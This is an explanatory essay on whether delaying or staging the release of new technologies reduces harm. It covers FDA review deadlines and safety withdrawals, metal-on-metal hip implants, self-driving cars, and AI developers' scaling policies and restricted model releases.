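# Does Slower Deployment of New Technology Reduce Accidents? The Evidence from Drugs, Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars and AI Models

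## What slower deployment means and how its effect is measured

Slower deployment means keeping a new technology from some or all of its possible users for a time after it is ready for use, usually so that defects are found before they can hurt many people. Drug regulators do this when they ask a company for another trial, medical device makers when they sell to a few hospitals first, city authorities when they open only some streets to self-driving cars, and AI companies when they give a model to selected partners before the public. Finding a defect early reduces the number of people it injures. But testers may find nothing, and people who would have benefited from the product go without it in the meantime. The sizes of these benefits and harms are very different for a cancer drug than for a hip implant or a chatbot, so which is larger can depend on the technology.

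### Four ways of slowing down

People use "slowing down" for policies that work quite differently. The bluntest is a hold-back delay, where a company or regulator withholds a finished product from all ordinary users for a time.

To a waiting patient, a longer review looks the same as any other delay. Review time is how long a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), takes to decide on an application after a company submits it. During a review, officials mostly reread existing data. They may notice something the company missed, but they won't find a harm that nobody in the trials suffered. Launch lag, usually called drug lag for medicines, is the time between a product's first sale anywhere and its sale in a given country. A country where a product launches later can learn from the experience of users abroad.

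In a staged rollout, the number or kind of people using the product grows in steps, with a check before each step. Software companies do this routinely. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system in which an engineer picks a target population, statistical tests monitor how the app behaves, and each stage ends with a decision to revert, hold or expand the rollout. The check matters more than the steps, because a company that widens access on a fixed schedule, regardless of what happens to the first users, only slows its sales. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another reason to release in stages: real users run into defects faster than testers do. It treats the right pace as a trade-off between failures and delivery time, with no single policy that suits every industry.

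Restricted access means releasing a product only to chosen users, with no fixed date for general release. These users are often specialists, so their experience may be a poor guide to what the public would do with the product. Sometimes restricted access has a different aim, as when the developer of an AI model that can find security flaws in software wants to give defenders a head start, meaning time to use the model before others obtain one of similar ability.

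*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by two MIT economists, separates learning by doing, where wider use of a technology produces information about its effects, from learning by waiting, where time alone does. Learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can take back, while learning by waiting postpones any benefits. A hold-back delay relies on waiting alone, and a staged rollout uses both. One can't fully replace the other, because some side effects take time to appear. For example, giving a pill to a million people for a month doesn't reveal what it does over ten years.

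### Rates, exposure and total harm

Exposure is the amount of use in which an accident could occur, such as patients treated or miles driven. The accident rate is the number of unintended harms divided by exposure, so total harm is the rate multiplied by exposure. A very low rate can therefore still produce a lot of harm when exposure is high. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 1.10 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven in 2025. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, and an estimated 36,640 people died.

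The same figures show how exposure affects the total. In 2014, 32,744 people died, at a rate of 1.08, almost identical to the 2025 rate. The 2025 toll was 12% higher, mostly because people drove about 10% more.

Delay can reduce either exposure or the accident rate. Less exposure means less total harm from the product, even if the product is no safer when it goes on sale. The accident rate falls only if somebody finds a fault during the delay and acts on it. A study that counts accidents without dividing by use cannot distinguish the two effects.

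### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose a product harms 1 user in 5,000, and nobody knows it yet. If *n* people use it, the chance that at least one of them suffers the harm is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ.

| Who uses the product | Chance of at least one case | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people in a trial | about 45% | 0.6 |
| 15,000 people in a first stage | about 95% | 3 |
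| 1 million people at an immediate launch | almost 100% | 200 |

So a trial of 3,000 people, which is large for drug development, is more likely than not to miss the problem. A first stage of 15,000 people will very probably reveal at least one case, but it will harm about three people. An immediate launch to a million people would harm about 200.

Doctors use a shortcut for this arithmetic called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has had an event, its true probability could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases of a particular harm is thus compatible with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, five times the rate in the example.

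Medicines are often tested on too few people before approval to reveal rare harms. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined the 200 new medicines that the European Union approved from 2000 to 2010. The median number of people who had taken a medicine before approval was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for medicines against rare diseases. If a medicine harms 1 in 5,000 people, the chance of seeing even one case is about 29% in the larger group and 8% in the smaller. Even fewer people are studied over long periods. For drugs that patients take for years, the international guideline recommends 1,000 to 1,500 people in total, but only 100 who have taken the drug for a full year.

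Even after doctors see a case of harm, they still have to work out whether the product caused it. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), its advice to drug companies, bases the evidence needed on how often the event happens without the drug. Severe liver injury and aplastic anemia (a failure of the bone marrow) almost never arise on their own, so one well-documented case with no other likely explanation is a signal of concern. Patients with heart disease sometimes die suddenly anyway, so doctors need a control group to tell whether a drug is causing such deaths. Heart attacks among users of the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 after five years on sale, were also hard to attribute to the drug without a control group.

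Detecting an increase in an event that already occurs without the product takes far more people. If an event already affects 1 person in 5,000 and a drug doubles the risk, Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 117,697 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The first stage of 15,000 people in the example would work well for detecting liver failure in healthy people. It would be close to useless for detecting a modest rise in heart attacks, unless someone also kept good records on comparable people not using the product.

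### When delay pays

The example has so far left out the product's benefit. Suppose it prevents one harm per 1,000 users a year. If the first 15,000 users have it and the other 985,000 wait a year, the delay leads to about 985 harms that the product would have prevented. Finding the defect in the first stage spares at most 197 people, so a year is far too long in this case, even though the rollout very probably exposes a real defect.

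The general condition is short. Delay pays when

*q* × *s* × *h* > *b* × *T*

Here *q* is the chance that the product has a serious hidden defect, *s* is the chance that the delay reveals it, and *h* is the harm per user if it stays hidden. On the other side, *b* is the harm the product prevents per user per year, and *T* is the delay in years. The number of users multiplies both sides, so it cancels.

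If the defect is certain to exist, the example's figures make the left side 1 × 0.95 × 0.0002, or 0.00019. Since *b* is 0.001, the delay must be shorter than 0.19 years, about ten weeks. If the chance of such a defect is one in four, the limit falls to about two and a half weeks. At the same odds, a hidden harm of 1 in 100 that was nearly certain to be detected would justify waiting up to two and a half years. A harm that common would go unnoticed in a trial of 3,000 only if it appeared late or looked like ordinary illness, as some harms do.

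The condition is a rough guide. It requires *h* and *b* to count equally serious harms, and it assumes that whoever finds the defect can remove the harm. The second assumption matters here because the example's product does more good than harm even with its defect, so withdrawing it would make matters worse. Finding the defect helps only if the maker can repair it or keep vulnerable people away from the product. The condition also leaves out relocated risk, which is harm that delay moves to other people, places, products or times.

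*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial for health economists, contrasts approving a treatment while research continues with delaying the decision until the research is done. Waiting looks better when the early decision would be expensive to undo. A company can withdraw a software update in an afternoon, but it can't do that with an implant.

Drug regulators could apply a version of this rule. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, propose that evidence for a drug is sufficient once the health that patients would lose by waiting for more research exceeds the health that the research would save. In their hypothetical example, a new drug has a 65% chance of curing a patient and the existing treatment has a 55% chance, but both figures are very uncertain. Patients would lose 127.4 years of good health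 by waiting two years for more research, but the research would save 435.5, so the regulator should wait.

That verdict depends on the assumption that patients who wait can still get the better treatment afterwards. The calculation therefore counts a loss of a tenth of a year of health per patient for each year of delay. If the missed chance of a cure were permanent, each of the roughly 900 patients who went without would lose about a year on average (a ten-percentage-point lower chance of gaining ten years), and the same rule would favor immediate approval.

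Of these terms, people are most likely to take *s* for granted. A delay helps reveal defects only if someone uses the time to look for them. Patients wait just as long when a company spends a year running a controlled trial as when its application spends a year in a queue, but only the trial has much chance of finding a defect.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in developing advanced AI, as opposed to deploying it. The value of a month's pause is the protection that safety research adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger from models already running. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds exposure to those models. In Gan's scenario, which rests on a forecasting group's judgments rather than measurements, an early month of pause is worth about twice as much if the computing power it frees goes into safety research.

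Faster safety research can justify either a longer or a shorter wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models the tradeoff between AI risk and the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay. Very fast safety progress favors an earlier launch because further waiting soon becomes unnecessary. Very slow progress also favors an earlier launch, because waiting does little to reduce the risk, unless the initial risk is so extreme that never launching is the best choice in the model.

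### Why the evidence is hard to read

Researchers cannot observe the same product both delayed and not delayed, so they compare it with other products, or with the same product elsewhere. But regulators do not choose at random which products to hurry. Drugs for life-threatening diseases often win approval on small safety databases, as the FDA's guidance acknowledges, because patients have few alternatives. If those drugs later turn out to cause more harm, the reason may be the faster approval, or it may be that the drugs are harsh and the patients very sick. This problem is called confounding, and it arises when something that influences both the speed and the harm can make one look like the cause of the other.

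Conversely, a company that sees a worrying sign early may enroll more patients, so a large trial can indicate a risky drug. Among the medicines that Duijnhoven and colleagues examined, the six that were later suspended or withdrawn had been tested in a median of 2,161 people, compared with 1,694 for those still on sale. With only six such drugs, the difference could easily be due to chance, and even a solid version of that result would not prove that testing makes drugs dangerous.

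Most studies measure harm by counting postmarket safety events, which include safety withdrawals, serious new warnings, recalls and alerts after a product is on sale. Many are based on spontaneous reports, which are suspected harms that a doctor, patient or company chose to report. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that nobody has verified a causal link in these reports and that they cannot show how often a harm occurs.

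The undercount is large, and it varies too much for any single correction factor to fix. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review of hospital practice, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of the 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting program, but staff at one Australian center had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs.

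The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. Doctors may report more about a new drug than about one they have prescribed for decades, and press coverage or a change in the law can also increase reporting. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that the growth in the European database after legal changes in 2012 seems to come mainly from non-serious reactions that patients and other non-professionals reported. This complicates studies of delay, because a careful staged rollout, in which the company asks its first users to report everything, could produce more reports per user than a careless launch of the same product.

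Recall counts have the same weakness. Annual recalls of medical devices in the United States rose 97% between 2003 and 2012, from 604 to 1,190. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* attributes most of the rise to better reporting. Part came from makers of radiology equipment, after press and regulatory attention to radiation doses, and part from firms that inspectors had cited for failing to report corrections and removals properly. Without those two groups, the increase was 27%. The number of recalls in the most serious class is a closer measure of danger, since a quarter of those recalls involved deaths, compared with 1% in a matched sample from the class below. But that number also rose, from 7 to 57, and the FDA attributes part of the rise to work by the agency and industry to improve infusion pumps, ventilators and defibrillators.

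## Four views of what delay does

Accident counts are hard to interpret, so people can look at the same withdrawals and recalls and reach opposite conclusions about delay. An essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described two camps in American drug policy, one holding that officials approve drugs too readily and the other that they reject them too readily. The author saw no obvious way to decide which was right, and both camps are still arguing. Other people now doubt that delay removes a risk at all, since the harm may occur somewhere else. Others think the length of a delay matters much less than what people do during it.

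The four views differ over parts of the rule that delay reduces harm when *q* × *s* × *h* exceeds *b* × *T*. Defenders of caution think hidden defects are common and serious, so that *q* and *h* are high. Their critics think regulators badly underestimate *b*, the harm that a product would prevent each year. People worried about relocated risk would subtract something from *q* × *s* × *h*, because part of the harm avoided happens elsewhere instead. People who care how the time is used think the result depends almost entirely on *s*, the chance that the delay reveals the defect.

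### Hurried reviews, and mistakes that are hard to undo

In June 2025 the FDA began offering some companies a decision within one to two months on drugs it judged to serve national interests. Companies could previously expect to wait six to ten months, according to *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law center. Supporters of the program say the agency has to try new things, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, objects in PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that a review this fast has no scientific precedent and that the FDA lacks the resources to do its usual detailed work in that time. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, told a conference that the timeline was almost an insult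 to the reviewers, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *DIA*.

These critics worry that reviewers will miss a problem already in the file, or will notice it and have no time to pursue it. They can hold this view without believing that a longer review would uncover harms that no trial patient suffered.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, offers an explanation of how hurry causes such mistakes. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews, and in exchange the FDA rules on applications within a set period. The limit was 12 months for a standard review and six for a priority one until Congress cut the standard limit to ten months in 1997. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports that Carpenter thinks missing a deadline mainly hurts the agency's reputation. Investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to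 weigh in as the date approaches, so a reviewer with a lingering doubt has to settle it quickly or accept blame for being late.

In a mathematical model that Carpenter built with Justin Grimmer, errors grow faster than the penalty for lateness, so doubling the penalty could quadruple the error or increase it even more. When Carpenter studied actual approvals with Jerry Avorn of Harvard Medical School and a medical student, they found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. Carpenter proposes paying for more reviewers and judging the agency by the quality of its reviews as well as their speed.

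Errors are worse when they are hard to reverse. An official who has doubts about a product before approval can ask for more data, but after approval many people may already have the product in their bodies before anyone raises those doubts. Surgeons had put metal-on-metal hip joints into more than a million patients by the time the joints' problems were widely understood, as the Danish surgeon Søren Overgaard points out in Healio's *Surgeons debate approaches for the safe, stepwise introduction of TJR implants* (2016). The joints shed tiny metal particles that could damage surrounding bone and tissue. Recalling the product didn't help the people who already had one, and those with painful joints faced years of blood tests and scans.

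Carpenter also defends the power to withhold approval, a separate matter from how fast officials use it. In *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that the FDA could publish its opinion and let people buy unapproved drugs at their own risk. He argues that companies would still run trials to win the agency's endorsement, just as Tesla spends heavily on research so it can charge more for a better car. Carpenter answers that drivers can judge a car by driving it, but patients who recover don't know whether a drug was the reason. Economists call drugs credence goods because buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. A company could therefore skip the trial and advertise instead, as sellers of patent medicines did in the 19th century.

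*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process* extends this point to the trials themselves, arguing that without a regulator to set standards in advance, cheap, poor trials would drive out expensive, good ones. This is a strong argument for making companies test their drugs, but it gives no reason for officials to take ten months rather than two to read the results.

Carpenter concedes that the FDA was too slow to allow COVID-19 tests. He also sees a case for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to get an answer sooner. But he thinks critics pick single cases where caution turned out badly and overlook the many where it served people well. He thinks officials' decisions should be judged by the information they had at the time, and he doesn't think the fact that vaccines turned out to be excellent proves that approving them earlier would have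 been a good bet.

### The deaths that nobody counts

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asked how many people had died while the FDA was considering a new drug that the agency then announced would start saving lives. At the time, a review generally took two to three years.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of a 1962 law that made companies prove a drug effective before selling it. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), past trends led him to expect about 41 new drugs a year after the law, but only about 16 appeared. Because drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before, Peltzman concluded that the law had kept out good drugs along with bad ones. He also concluded that consumers were no better off than if they had paid a tax of 5% to 10% on their prescriptions.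 He wrote that before the law, consumers' losses from ineffective or hastily marketed drugs seemed "trivial compared to their gains from innovation."

In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson make the harsher claim that the 1962 law has led to more deaths than thalidomide did, because companies have developed fewer useful medicines since it passed. Congress passed the law after thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken the drug.

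Carpenter replies that Peltzman counted new drugs, so the finding is mainly about how government regulates research, and many of the rules on research came from Congress. Even if the FDA reviewed applications in half the time, it would still ask for the same trials, and drugs that companies never developed would still be missing.

Incentives are the usual explanation for why a public health agency would keep making a mistake as harmful as the one Peltzman reported. Econlib, an economics website, cites Milton Friedman, who said that an FDA employee who approves another thalidomide will be publicly blamed and lose their job, while nobody will ever know if the employee turns down a drug that might have saved millions of people.

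*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* gives the fullest version of this argument. Reporters visit the hospital and interview the parents when a drug makes a child gravely ill, but if a child dies of a disease that a withheld drug would have cured, the parents probably never learn that the drug existed, so they have nobody to blame. People with AIDS were an exception because they were well organized and knew what they were waiting for. The page also quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were convincing but would not sign, saying, "If anything goes wrong, think how bad it will look."

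This leads to an argument for tolerating more bad approvals. When a harmful drug is approved, patients and doctors complain, lawyers sue, and sales fall, which tends to correct the mistake. Nothing similar happens when officials withhold a good drug. If faster approval caused hundreds of extra deaths but prevented thousands, the public would be better off even though the agency would look worse.

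The argument is weaker for a drug like Vioxx. Nobody could tell which heart attacks it had caused, so its victims were about as hard to identify as the people who die waiting for a delayed drug.

Carpenter and his opponents agree that FDA officials care about their reputations, but disagree about whether this slows approvals or speeds them up. Miller's supervisor feared that a quick approval would look careless, while Carpenter's reviewers fear that a late one will look obstructive. Both accounts could be right, since Miller's story dates from before the 1992 deadlines. If so, Congress may have replaced a bias toward delay with a bias toward haste, or the two may roughly cancel out.

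Few people in this camp want regulators to stop checking. In *Cost of Caution*, Sun and Philipson (2010) put a dollar value on what patients lost while waiting for three groups of successful drugs, and they ask regulators to weigh the benefits patients are denied as carefully as the risks. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *PDUFA*, praises the 1992 fee law because companies paid for extra reviewers and patients got drugs sooner, and an analysis by Tomas Philipson and colleagues found no loss of safety. Carpenter also wants more reviewers but objects to the deadlines that came with the fees.

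Nidhi Kalra and David Groves make a similar case for self-driving cars in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*. In their model, waiting for a nearly perfect car never led to fewer deaths in the long run than allowing one that was 10% safer than the average human driver. Their argument depends on the same neglected comparison, because a city that keeps an imperfect self-driving car off its streets still has human drivers, whose crashes cause no scandal because people are used to them. It also depends on the cars improving with use. Waiting would do far less harm if engineers could make the cars much safer just as quickly without putting them on the road, but Kalra and Groves find that implausible.

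### Risk that turns up elsewhere

Thalidomide is the standard example of a delay that prevented harm, because the FDA had not approved the drug when it was found to cause birth defects. Hooper and Henderson (Cato Institute, 2024) argue, however, that nothing in the data the FDA had gave its reviewers reason to suspect the danger. The link to birth defects first became apparent in Germany and Australia, where the drug was on sale.

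On this account, American families were safer because families elsewhere had been exposed first. Launch lag is still a real benefit to the country that waits, and it would be perverse to wish that more children had been harmed. But if every country had waited to learn from the others, none would have learned anything unless somebody had used the time to run better tests.

People can also be harmed by what they use while they wait. Mulligan points out that many turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, which nobody has to prove safe or effective, and that people used such substitutes heavily before COVID-19 vaccines were approved. A regulator who counts only the side effects of approved products will miss any harm from these substitutes. In the RAND argument, human driving is likewise the more dangerous option that people keep using while they wait for self-driving cars.

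For AI, the concern is mostly about competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it has since dropped that promise. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused to build safety measures while others kept going, the least careful companies could set the pace, and the one that paused could lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from the stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry.

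Anthropic would lose money by pausing, so it has an interest in believing this. The strength of the argument depends on facts about rivals, such as how far behind they are and whether a leading company's pause would shame or encourage them into pausing too. If the nearest competitor were two years behind, a three-month pause would hardly change who set the pace. The policy allows for cooperation, because it commits Anthropic to stricter measures where it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking them too. So the argument counts against one company slowing down alone, but it doesn't weaken the case for a rule that binds everyone and may even strengthen it.

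GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to announce it. A rule meant to slow dangerous products can therefore make their developers less willing to find out, or admit, how dangerous they are.

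### What people do with the time

The threat of a delay was also meant to make developers work urgently on reducing risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes this as one of the original goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company that could not train a stronger model until certain protections were in place would hurry to build them, and if it finished in time, it would not have to wait.

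Orthopedic surgeons have argued for decades about how best to use a waiting period. Henrik Malchau, a Swedish surgeon whose 1995 thesis recommended introducing hip implants in steps, tells Healio that he would have released metal-on-metal joints to about 1,000 patients, in countries with good joint replacement registries, and followed those patients for three years. He guesses that surgeons could then have foreseen the problems that emerged after seven to ten years.

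The numbers support his argument. A fault that affects one patient in ten would produce about 100 cases among 1,000 patients, so surgeons don't need the enormous samples required to detect rare drug reactions. His argument is weaker on timing, because three years of monitoring can warn of failures in the seventh year only if the implant shows some early sign of trouble. Advocates therefore want precise X-ray measurements of how far an implant shifts in the bone, alongside patients' own reports and registry data.

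Overgaard expects this kind of testing to take four or five years, and thinks manufacturers would recover the cost by selling more of a safer product. Rob Nelissen, a Dutch surgeon, predicts that it would also lead to better designs. He says a maker that gets poor results after two years would have to improve the implant, whereas much of what companies now call innovation is marketing.

The Belgian surgeon Johan Bellemans thinks they underestimate the drawbacks of delay. He expects almost a decade to pass before a new design reaches the public. Modern knee replacements often failed at first, and surgeons and engineers made them successful through a series of small refinements. Under the proposed rules, he says, neither those early knees nor their successors would ever have reached patients. Nelissen would presumably answer that the same refinements could have been made with fewer patients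 receiving implants that failed. Bellemans doesn't reject the principle, though. He wants more clinical data, better registries and surgeons who take responsibility for reporting failures. He finds today's registries slow and poor at spotting bad implants. If he is right, a limited release that relies on them would delay the product without revealing much.

Even Peltzman has argued for starting small. In an interview that Cafe Hayek (2006) summarizes, he discusses early air bags, which inflated with enough force to kill some women and children. If only one state or manufacturer had made them too powerful, he says, people would have learned from the mistake and fixed it, but a national requirement spread it everywhere. His objection to regulators is therefore compatible with a staged rollout, as long as somebody is allowed to go first.

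AI companies use the delay differently, because the danger they describe lies partly in other people's software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to a model that finds security flaws, so that they could repair their systems before similar models spread. Anthropic thus treats competitors' progress as a reason to hold a product back, although it had also treated it as a reason not to promise a pause. The two positions are consistent if defenders can repair enough in the interval. A six-month head start helps a company that can fix its software in three months much more than a hospital that takes years to install an update.

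Simon Willison, a developer who had no part in the project, called the extra time a reasonable trade-off in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He also noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement about it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised a practical doubt about whether the partners can fix the internet before others catch up.

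### Both sides claim public trust

A vaccine that most people refuse does little good, so trust can matter more than a few weeks' difference in approval dates. In 2020, many Americans expected political pressure to hurry a COVID-19 vaccine. Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *Regulatory Decision-making on COVID-19 Vaccines During a Public Health Emergency*, urged the FDA to keep to its existing scientific procedures, to protect people's willingness to take the vaccine as well as its safety. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that they had written elsewhere of the public's "eroding trust" in this part of American science policy.

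Carpenter told Cowen that approving a COVID-19 vaccine in May or June 2020 would have been a social catastrophe, with tens of millions of people refusing it. He cited surveys from that summer in which the share of people willing to be vaccinated fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and he linked the drop to irregular FDA decisions on COVID-19 treatments. He also believes confidence recovered partly because approval came after the presidential election.

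Carpenter's other example is eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the FDA approved although its advisory committee had voted against it. Many insurers then declined to pay for it, saying they didn't know whether it worked. These were informed buyers, and Carpenter thinks their reluctance may have been rational. It made the approval worth much less to patients' families than it seemed.

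Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model a company and a regulator that are both unsure how good a product is. The regulator sets a higher standard than the company would, so the company has to run experiments it would otherwise have skipped, and everyone can see the results. Buyers then know more about the product, so they use it more and switch more readily to better products, even if the regulator has done little to improve average quality. Because buyers' confidence in this model comes from the experiments, a longer review alone would not increase it. They caution that the model leaves out many of the costs of regulation.

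Cowen draws the opposite lesson from the pandemic, that officials who visibly hesitate make people afraid. Britain was the first country to approve the Pfizer vaccine and was quick to approve AstraZeneca's, and it had some of the lowest vaccine hesitancy in the world. He suggests that people relax when they see that a relative has been vaccinated and is fine. He blames European leaders for much of the distrust of the AstraZeneca vaccine, because they criticized it in public and kept changing their minds about which age groups should get it.

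Carpenter replies that the British trusted their National Health Service and a British company, and that AstraZeneca had damaged its own reputation through manufacturing and data problems. Britain alone can't settle the question, because it differed from its neighbors in all these ways at once. Edward Valstar, a Dutch researcher, tells Healio that surgeons and health insurers have lost confidence in new implant designs because earlier products failed, and that introducing new designs in steps is the only way to win it back.

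### Where the views can be tested

These camps disagree on five factual questions. The most direct is whether review speed affects safety. If Carpenter is right, drugs that officials approve under pressure should later have more safety problems than similar drugs approved without it. If Tabarrok is right, hiring more reviewers should shorten the wait and leave the safety record about the same.

How much people lose by waiting depends on how well the product works, how many people need it, and what they use in the meantime. The choice of examples can determine the answer. Sun and Philipson, for instance, deliberately picked drugs that had turned out to be successes, whereas a regulator has to decide before knowing which drugs will succeed.

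It is also uncertain whether limited first use catches faults. For it to work, Malchau's 1,000 patients would have to show signs of trouble early enough, and somebody would have to stop or change the product in response. For AI models that find software flaws, the benefit depends on how many flaws defenders repair before attackers have similar tools.

A fourth question is whether delay reduces harm or shifts it to other people. Fewer injuries from a delayed product could mean that people are safer, or that patients abroad, customers of a less careful company or users of an older product are getting hurt instead. Researchers can't tell which from the figures of the country or company that waited.

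Finally, Carpenter and Cowen disagree about how the public reacts, but both would judge the question by how many people take the product once they can.

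## Whether faster drug review leads to more safety problems

Drug approval is a good test of whether faster review reduces safety, because Congress changed the speed by law and the FDA has decades of records on how the drugs fared afterwards. For two decades before 1992, the agency had no deadline for its reviews. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) imposed one that year, and researchers still disagree about whether it hurt patients. They are often discussing different problems: a short review, a rush in the last few weeks of a review, or limited trial evidence. A drug can have any one of these problems without the others.

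### What the 1992 law changed

The fee for a drug application was $573,500 in fiscal 2004. In return, the FDA aims to decide on nine out of ten applications by the deadline, which is now six months for priority drugs and ten for standard ones. Missing that target could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. A decision one week late counts as a miss just as much as one six months late, so the pressure to finish peaks right before the deadline and then drops.

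Reviewers can meet the law's deadline by either approving or rejecting a drug. In the program's early years, they could also meet it by telling a company that its drug was "approvable" once the company had fixed certain problems.

Average FDA review time fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, cite an estimate that the user-fee law caused about two-thirds of the fall. They also explain why nobody can work out the effect on safety from theory alone. Less time should mean more missed problems, but the fees paid for more reviewers, and a larger team might find the same problems sooner. Companies were also testing new drugs on more patients, but they were launching more of them in the United States first, which left the FDA with less foreign experience.

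Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 mixes all of this together. Three groups, one of them at the FDA, have made that comparison and found that companies withdrew about the same share of new drugs in both periods. *How safe are new drugs?* reports a similar pattern in Canada, where 4.2% of the drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, with no difference between the four five-year periods. Canadian reports of suspected reactions rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. The paper raises the possibility that review was becoming less strict, though doctors may simply have started reporting more.

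### Seven drugs out of 97

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared 313 new drugs by when in the review the FDA had approved them, rather than by era. Companies later withdrew seven of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline and four of the other 216. The odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high in the first group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

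In the same paper, the length of the review had no relation to later safety problems. People who cite the study against fast approval tend to leave this out. A priority drug that the FDA approves in month four has had a quicker review than one it approves in month six, but the second drug is in the group with more safety problems. If the result is right, the danger comes from rushing to finish a review, which can happen after six months or after twelve.

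The finding is based on only 11 withdrawals. If these had been distributed at random among the 313 drugs, the deadline group would have had about 3.4 of them on average, and seven or more about one time in 40, which is unlikely enough to take seriously. But if two of the seven drugs really belonged in the other group, the odds ratio from the raw counts would drop from 4.1 to 2.0, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. (The published ratio is higher than the raw one, presumably because of statistical adjustments.) The deadline group had about five more withdrawals than the other drugs' withdrawal rate would predict.

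So a few mistakes in the data could overturn the result. Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA replied in the same journal within months, disputing both the data and the robustness of the result.

A 2012 paper by Carpenter and different coauthors covers a longer period. Its first half shows that the deadlines changed when the FDA approves drugs, a finding that is hard to dispute. After 1992, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs from before the law show no such peak, and when Congress moved the standard deadline from twelve months to ten, the peak for standard drugs moved too.

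The second half of the paper examines the safety of 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the strongest kind the FDA puts on a label, and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the rest. Safety alerts were also more common. The margins of error are still very wide, with the paper's standard errors implying a range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Many of these drugs must also have been in the 2008 sample, so this isn't an independent test.

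Reviewers can clear the easy drugs early, so the ones still undecided near the deadline may be those that raised doubts. This could explain the pattern even if no review was rushed. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. They also compared them with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. The results held up, although the researchers accept that no such method can rule out every hidden difference.

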